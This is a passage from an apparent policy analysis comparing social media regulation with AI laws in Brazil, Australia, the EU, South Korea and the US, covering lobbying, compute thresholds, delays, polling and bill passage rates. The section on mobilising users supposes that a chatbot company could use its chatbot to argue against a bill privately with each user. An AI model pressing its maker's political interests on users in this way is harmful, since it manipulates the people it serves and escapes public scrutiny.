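Many of the people who fought over Bill 2630, the fake news bill, are now involved in the AI bill, but the companies are campaigning differently. They opposed Bill 2630 under their own names, whereas on the AI bill they have worked mostly through associations, law firms and the CNI, whose influence Zanatta considered significant. This approach had a precedent in the earlier fight, whose participants told Spagnuolo and colleagues that technology lobbyists had pressed national business confederations with little connection to technology to oppose Bill 2630.

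Senate sources told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that companies were drafting senators' amendments, but the Senate refused to release its visitor lists for the committee's final meetings. Without documents like those Agência Pública found in the Chamber in 2022, the claim remains hearsay.

Leitão describes the companies' strategy as delaying the vote for as long as possible, then removing the substance from the text and leaving the difficult subjects to later regulation. His clearest evidence concerns a separate bill, which would give Brazil's competition authority new powers over large platforms. The Digital Council and ALAI, two associations that had fought Bill 2630, distributed letters against the competition bill in deputies' offices. Nikolas Ferreira, a deputy from Bolsonaro's party, said it would open the way to censorship. Free speech has evidently become a general argument against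 regulating these companies, even when a bill has little to do with speech.

Ribeiro has attracted suspicion. Prado (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that he also handled the bill on tax breaks for data centres, which were originally expected to cost 7.2 billion reais over three years, and that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. He is reportedly working with Arthur Lira, the former Speaker, to weaken the competition bill. This does not prove that the companies control the AI bill, and Ribeiro has contradicted them on copyright, telling O Globo that his text would make clear that developers must pay for content at every stage, including training.

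Brazil's courts have again acted while Congress waited. The São Paulo ruling on Meta is one example. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) gives another, the electoral court's strict rules on AI, which companies had to follow in the 2026 campaign.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to manage risks, test systems before and after release, keep records, allow human intervention, and let people challenge decisions that affected them. They would also have had to show compliance through conformity assessments. The proposal treated the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk whatever their use, on the grounds that nobody could foresee everything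 they might do.

The paper left open whether to amend existing laws or pass a new AI act. Before the government chose, Labor won the May 2025 election and Husic lost his place in the ministry. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked where existing law fell short. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set the guardrails aside and relied on existing laws, backed by a new AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding.

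The Commission's advice was reasonable, since consumer, privacy and discrimination law already cover many uses of AI. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because those laws mostly apply after someone is harmed. In 2026 Parliament brought chatbots under the Digital Duty of Care Act, but the government does not appear to have revived the guardrails.

The government dropped the law because it no longer wanted it, not because it lacked votes. Labor could pass bills through the Senate with the Greens, as it did with the duty of care, and the Greens wanted stricter rules on technology. American trade pressure may have contributed to the decision, though the government cited productivity. Studies of failed bills miss cases like this one, where no bill reached parliament.

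Australia was firmer on copyright. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception that would have let AI companies train on Australian work without permission. In both Australia and Brazil, creators and publishers have kept politicians' attention more easily than advocates of safety testing have.

### How the EU passed its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed detailed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. It did not cover general-purpose models, which became the main subject of dispute after ChatGPT appeared.

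TIME magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, telling them that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, and that several of the changes it wanted had reached the text of the AI Act. The European Parliament nevertheless voted that June for duties on developers of the large models underlying products like ChatGPT.

The most effective opposition to binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act came from European governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those rules with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Domestic newspapers had often supported platform bills because they stood to receive money from them, but some of the most influential domestic companies wanted to avoid the AI rules.

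Negotiators settled in December 2023 on two levels of duty. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore pass the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

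The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. An election was due that June, so the negotiators were short of time, like the sponsors of C-63. But the main EU institutions all wanted a law, and the deadline pushed them to compromise instead of encouraging opponents to wait for the election.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet their duties. Developers that follow its safety chapter write a framework for managing severe risks and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but would have to show in some other way that it did.

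### The July 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for uses such as hiring and credit as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for the first group.

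The companies got much of what they had asked for, but they also had a good argument, because the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late and several countries had not chosen their regulators. The Commission could have avoided part of the problem by starting work on the standards sooner. The amendment left the main duties on general-purpose models in place.

The amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an outcry in January 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress women and children in photographs. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. The amendment delayed broad duties whose beneficiaries are hard to identify, while adding a narrow ban on practices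 with obvious victims.

### South Korea passes a mild law

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The president had declared martial law three weeks earlier and the Assembly had since impeached him, but the bill still passed because the main parties had already agreed on it. It merged 19 bills and combined support for the industry with regulation, which gave supporters of each a reason to vote for it.

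The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. They must also manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and loans. Extra safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have global revenue of 1 trillion won, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily Korean users.

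| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations that bring extra duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Banned uses | Yes | None |
| Maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer | €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about US$20,000) |
| Delay | High-risk duties put off until December 2027 and August 2028 | No fines for at least a year after January 2026 |

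The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, and to investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths. Start-ups had complained that they were not ready. Civil society groups objected that the law gave few rights to the people AI systems affect. With fines this small, a large developer that ignored the law even after the grace period would lose little besides its reputation and the government's goodwill.

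### Would AI companies leave?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It stayed and later signed the code of practice.

The same reasoning explains why Meta blocked news in Canada and why OpenAI stayed in Europe. News was a small part of Facebook, but a chatbot company that leaves Europe gives up its whole business there. Suppose a developer has US$10 billion in yearly revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, and keeps half of that European revenue after paying to run its models. Leaving would cost it US$1 billion a year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, 3% of revenue, would be US$300 million. Complying would probably cost far less than either, because the developer can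 test a model once and sell it everywhere.

Withholding a single product costs a company less than leaving a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a model that could handle images as well as text in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute was mainly about privacy law. OpenAI had gone further in March 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It restored the service within about four weeks, after giving users more information and control over their data. Threats to delay a feature are therefore more believable than threats to leave, at least in a market as large as the EU.

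### How the six expectations did

The most consistent pattern was delay after passage. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems just before they took effect, and South Korea suspended its fines in advance.

The evidence is mixed on whether combining several subjects in one bill makes it harder to pass. AIDA was held up by the privacy provisions in the same bill, and publishers and technology companies have fought over the copyright chapter of Brazil's AI bill as they fought over payment for news in Bill 2630. But South Korea's law passed partly because it combined subsidies with rules, and the EU's Act is broader than any of the failed bills. Breadth seems to do little harm to a bill's chances when the largest parties have agreed on the whole package.

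Running out of time killed AIDA, as it had C-63. In Brussels a deadline helped, and Brazil's bill has survived two missed ones.

The expectation that rejected proposals return in narrower form held in Canada and perhaps in Australia, where chatbot rules passed or advanced after general AI rules had failed. But the chatbot rules came from work on online safety, so they are not really narrower versions of the old proposals. Victims mattered for the nudification ban but hardly at all for the general AI laws.

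AI developers have found fewer easy ways to avoid regulation than platforms did under the news laws. Meta could decline to sign the EU's code of practice, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. No large developer has left the European market because of the Act.

The platform cases would have misled anyone forecasting Bill 2338. After the Senate's cuts, little in the bill could restrict lawful speech. It also had allies in the media, and its support among senators was so broad that nobody asked for a recorded vote. By the measures that best separated the platform bills that passed from those that failed, it should have passed the Chamber in 2025. It did not, because the Speaker was unwilling to put it to a vote before the two chambers had settled their differences.

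## Where does the comparison between platforms and frontier AI break down?

The comparison works best for rules on chatbots, which the public uses much as it uses social media, and worst for rules on how developers test and secure their most capable models. Testing and security rules largely avoid the dispute over speech that damaged many platform bills. But they aim to prevent disasters that voters have not seen, and they apply to products that governments want for their own security.

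### What the two fields share

Google and Meta have fought both platform and AI laws, as have some technology lobbying groups, but they don't always make the same arguments against both. NetChoice, a trade association, objected to both versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and attacked the Senate's version as censorship, an objection that would make little sense against a safety audit. It also objects to the audits in a bipartisan federal AI bill, which its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

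Carlton and Neikrie, who both worked for groups that wanted stricter rules on social media, made an early case for the comparison in *To Move Forward with AI* (2023). They argued that social media companies also led in AI because only large firms could afford the computing power and the long wait for a return. That was half right, since Google is still among the leaders but OpenAI and Anthropic did not start as platforms. Their warning that public support for regulation often produces no law has proved more accurate.

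Appel (2024) compares the two more systematically in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, checking 21 features of each technology and finding that they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to them, moderate content, and use algorithms whose decisions are opaque. They also attract the same complaints. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, critics accused it of bias against conservatives, as they had accused Facebook almost a decade earlier. Appel's comparison supports treating a chatbot somewhat like a platform, but because she was writing about content moderation, it has little bearing on how a developer should protect a model from theft.

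### Testing instead of posts

Frontier AI bills mostly regulate the developer's own conduct. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a federal proposal that would not require anyone to decide whether a post was hateful or false. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. Those with $50 million in yearly revenue would publish a transparency report with each release. Those with $500 million would also publish a safety framework and undergo an outside audit twice a year.

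This difference probably matters most, because arguments over speech reliably divide American parties. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* notes that in 2015, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election, Democrats came to want platforms to remove more content, while Republicans wanted them to remove less. CSIS warned that regulating content would probably destroy any agreement between the parties on AI too.

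A law that requires testing can still raise free speech questions. Carlton and Neikrie praised California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 as a law about design rather than content. NetChoice sued, and in August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the code's requirement that companies report on the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and act as censors. An AI developer could similarly challenge a duty to publish a safety framework. That challenge would probably be weaker, since a test of whether a model can help build a weapon concerns the company's own product, but a judge might not accept the distinction.

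The distinction also becomes less clear when a law covers what a model tells people. The chatbot duties in Canada's Bill C-34 are rules about content, and Brazil's senators argued over "information integrity" in an AI bill much as deputies had argued over fake news.

### Harms that have mostly not happened

When Britain's Parliament debated online safety, a coroner had already examined Molly Russell's death. Supporters of frontier AI laws, by contrast, have to rely largely on predictions, which can be wrong. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* gives the example of AI-assisted pathogens. Advocates used this risk to make the dangers of AI vivid, and some officials came to believe it was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that the risk at that time was limited, the advocates lost credibility. Officials might then discount a later, better-founded warning.

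The same article points out that rules for future technology impose costs before they deliver benefits. The benefits may also be impossible to see. For example, nobody can show voters a cyberattack that an audit prevented, but a developer can document its legal costs.

The harms from frontier AI are less hypothetical than they were, at least for cyberattacks. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in Washington without first causing a disaster. Demonstrating a capability can therefore have some of the persuasive effect that victims have in debates on child safety. It seems to persuade officials who understand the demonstration more than it persuades the public.

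### Companies that ask for rules

Some frontier AI developers have called for regulation and endorsed particular state laws, but Google and Meta never did anything comparable for Brazil's Bill 2630 or Canada's Online News Act. OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes in its comparison of frontier AI rules. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

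AI companies' public support for regulation sets them apart from platforms less than it seems to. Mark Zuckerberg asked governments for new internet rules in a 2019 newspaper article, and his company then fought many of the rules they proposed. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, suspects AI companies of doing the same. He sums up their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

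Penniman's claim is too sweeping, because the companies disagree with each other and some have accepted outside audits. But a company gives up nothing by asking for rules in general. Its support means more when a bill would make it do something it isn't already doing, and the frontier laws passed so far require little that is new. The split within the industry may matter more than anyone's sincerity, because a legislator who hears that audits are unworkable can now point to a large developer that disagrees. Brazilian deputies had no such company to point to in 2023.

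### Models that governments want

Frontier models have military value, whereas no government thought it needed Facebook's news feed for its defence. That value gives officials a reason to inspect models and control who can use them, but also a reason not to slow developers down. President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

Congress can move quickly when it regards a platform as a security problem. In the spring of 2024, it took seven weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. But TikTok had a foreign owner, unlike the leading American AI developers. The closest parallel so far is the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, which restricted foreigners' access but let the company continue its research.

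#### Losing a model

A country might also suffer more from losing a frontier model than Canada did from losing news on Facebook. Companies build models into their software and daily work, and replacing one takes time. The Productivity Commission estimates that AI could add an average of A$11.6 billion a year to Australia's economy. If one developer's withdrawal cost Australia 5% of that for a year, a share chosen purely for illustration, the loss would be A$580 million, more than twice what the news bargaining code brought publishers each year.

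The true loss depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. If a rival's model can do nearly the same work, the loss could be small, as it would have been for many Australians if Bing had replaced Google. A developer's threat to leave is less believable than Meta's threat to block news, but it would frighten a government more if the government believed it.

For most countries, the US government, rather than the company, may decide whether users keep access. The June directive showed that it can cut off foreign users. A foreign government planning a strict AI law might reasonably worry more about Washington's reaction than the developer's.

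### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Democrats and most Republicans want stricter rules on AI. An October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

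Few voters base their vote on AI. After the November midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills. A September survey of 1,502 registered voters also ranked AI last of 13 issues. The survey was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York politician whom AI super PACs had attacked (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Bores's group would have gained from finding that voters cared about AI, so its result is more believable. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

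Voters who do care about AI may want something other than a frontier safety law, since a safety framework doesn't address economic disruption, electricity bills or water use. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition or illegal immigration. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, respondents who were asked to choose leaned towards worrying about economic disruption rather than AI escaping human control. The local votes against data centres also had much to do with electricity bills and water.

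Like AI regulation, platform regulation had broad support but received little attention. Bill 2630 collapsed even though most Brazilians wanted platforms regulated. AI is more unusual in that few people think either party is better at handling it, according to the AP-NORC poll. Social media was in much the same position in 2015, so this could change.

The public also seems to like the idea of auditors. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. Illinois has given auditors roughly that role, though an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may not be as independent as people have in mind.

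### Can AI companies mobilise their users?

Google campaigned against Bill 2630 on its homepage, and Telegram messaged all its users in Brazil. A chatbot company could do the same, possibly with more effect. Appel observes that a social network connects people to each other, while a chatbot's users talk to the chatbot. The company could therefore use the chatbot to argue against a bill with each user separately, in answer to that person's questions. Researchers in Rio de Janeiro could monitor Google's campaign because the advertisements were public, but they would find it much harder to monitor millions of private conversations.

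But frontier AI laws give users little reason to be angry. An audit, for example, doesn't change what a chatbot can do for its user. Users also want regulation. Navigator Research found majority support for more regulation even among the heaviest AI users. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 43% of the small group who expected AI to have a very positive effect said the government had done too little, while 53% thought the level of regulation was about right.

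One argument companies might use has already done badly in focus groups. When Buchanan told participants that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked, so they saw no need for more data centres.

TikTok's appeal to its users in March 2024 is another warning. The company showed American users a notice urging them to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. Callers flooded congressional offices, and a House committee approved the bill the same day, 50 to 0. Some members took the calls as proof that TikTok had the influence they feared.

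The AI industry's largest political effort so far, the super PAC network Leading the Future, has addressed voters rather than users. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, but its results were poor. Those results don't show how a campaign through AI products would do. Such a campaign would have its best chance against a law that removed a popular model or feature, such as a ban on risky releases. Rules on chatbots' behaviour could also annoy users, especially if a bot had to end conversations.

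### Two readings of social media's history

In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on AI that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake. Carlton and Neikrie argued that once a technology is deeply embedded in work, politics and daily life, its makers are largely beyond accountability, so legislators have only a short time to act. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. A technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, control is difficult.

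ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies, rejects the lesson. Its *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that earlier rules would not clearly have made social media better. People still disagree about whether platforms should remove more or less content, and Congress has failed for years to pass even a privacy law that most members say they want. Rules can also backfire, and ITIF cites efforts to save local journalism that reduce access to news. Canada's Online News Act had that effect on Facebook.

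R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* blames haste for flaws in social media bills. A 2022 Minnesota bill would have banned large platforms from using algorithms to direct users' posts to minors. It did not specify which algorithms, so it would have covered even a feed that showed the newest posts first. A 2021 federal bill would have let the health secretary define health misinformation, a power that would have passed to whichever party won the next election. R Street found early AI bills gentler, partly because several required officials to study a risk before regulating it.

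The platform bills give each side some support. Australia and the EU imposed strict duties on companies that had been giants for years, so entrenchment did not prevent regulation, but it did make regulation harder, as Facebook showed when it blocked news for Australians. Haste also explains less than R Street suggests, since Brazil's Bill 2630 had been in Congress for almost three years and still contained a carelessly drafted list of crimes.

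ITIF's argument is strongest against detailed rules based on guesses about the future. It is weaker against requirements to test models and report incidents, because these produce the evidence ITIF wants legislators to have before they go further. Acting early also has fewer downsides when a law applies only to companies with $500 million in revenue.

### What a dozen cases can't show

The twelve platform bills compared earlier can suggest why bills pass or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a particular AI bill is to pass. The comparison includes them because they are well known, and bills usually become well known by causing a fight, so it leaves out bills that passed or failed quietly.

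Seven of the eleven bills that had reached an outcome passed, or 64%. Even if those eleven were a random sample of all platform bills, a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would run from about 31% to 89%.

The pattern on speech looks stronger, but it depends on two debatable ratings. All four failed bills had a real or disputed speech problem, and none of the seven successful ones did. There are 330 ways to choose four bills from eleven, so if speech had no connection with failure, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 330. However, KOSA's sponsors would say that it does not restrict lawful speech, and many critics of Britain's Online Safety Act would say that the Act does. With both ratings switched, three of the four bills with a speech problem failed. The chance of a match at least that close is 29 in 330, or about 1 in 11.

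Even that figure overstates how well the comparison predicts outcomes, because it used seven factors and so had seven chances to find a striking pattern. A fairer test would also have had people rate the bills when they were introduced, before the outcomes were known. The AI bills come closer to such a test, and the speech factor predicted their fate poorly. SB 1047 and Brazil's Bill 2338 both ran into trouble without raising much of a speech problem.

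### How often AI bills pass

Larger counts of bills give a better starting point. *From Proposals to Enactment* (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, 2025) tracks the outcomes of 150 AI bills introduced in the US Congress between 2017 and August 2025. It reports that Congress passed or rejected only 4.23% of them, compared with 6.25% of all bills.

The 4.23% does not match the source's own counts of three bills passed and one declined, which together make up 2.7% of 150. Six bills out of 142 would give 4.23%, so the figure may come from a different version of the data. The source also counts 89 bills that stalled in committee, 26 that saw no action after introduction, 14 that expired and 13 that waited on a calendar for a vote. All the categories total 146 bills, not 150.

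The sample can't be complete either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 181 AI bills proposed in Congress in 2023 alone. Bills from 2025 had more than a year left to pass when the data ended. Counting by bill also misses laws passed as part of other bills, as the National AI Initiative Act was in the defence bill for 2021.

The study's surprising finding that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall rests on weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.027, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result about 3% of the time. But the model tested 12 factors, and the correction for multiple tests that the study describes would normally require a p-value below about 0.004. With only four bills passed or declined, almost any pattern is fragile. Sponsors may also gather around prominent bills that are already controversial.

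The study does establish that most AI bills in Congress die without a vote, and that none of the three that passed was about AI safety. State legislatures pass a much larger share:

| Bills counted | Number | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2017 to August 2025 | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| States, 2023 | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| States, active in 2025 (to August) | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |

The counts in the first row come from Khan and colleagues, those in the second from the study of local officials, and those in the third from the Consumer Federation of America (2025). The Federation used its figure to argue that few AI bills become law, in response to complaints about a patchwork of state rules. The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* found only 386 in all 50 states by October 2025.

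Much of the gap between Congress and the states seems to be real. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (2026), Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state bills and found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. They also found that referral to a specialist committee mattered most for whether a bill reached a floor vote, while agreement between the parties mattered most for whether it became law.

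#### Why parliaments look so different

None of these rates applies to Canada's C-34 or Australia's duty of care. Any member of Congress can easily introduce a bill, and many do so to make a point or please a group of voters. In a parliamentary system, ministers approve a government bill before it is introduced and usually have the votes and control of the timetable to pass it, so most government bills become law. C-63 and Canada's AI bill, C-27, were exceptions under a minority government.

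When governments pass a high share of their bills, it is partly because ministers dropped other proposals before they reached parliament. Suppose a government considers 20 measures, abandons 12 before drafting a bill, and passes seven of the remaining eight. It has passed 88% of its bills, but only 35% of the measures it considered. Australia's AI guardrails would be among the 12, so a count of failed bills would miss them.

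Brazil is more like the United States than like Canada or Australia. Senators introduced both Bill 2630 and the AI bill, so no government had secured a majority for either before it was introduced.
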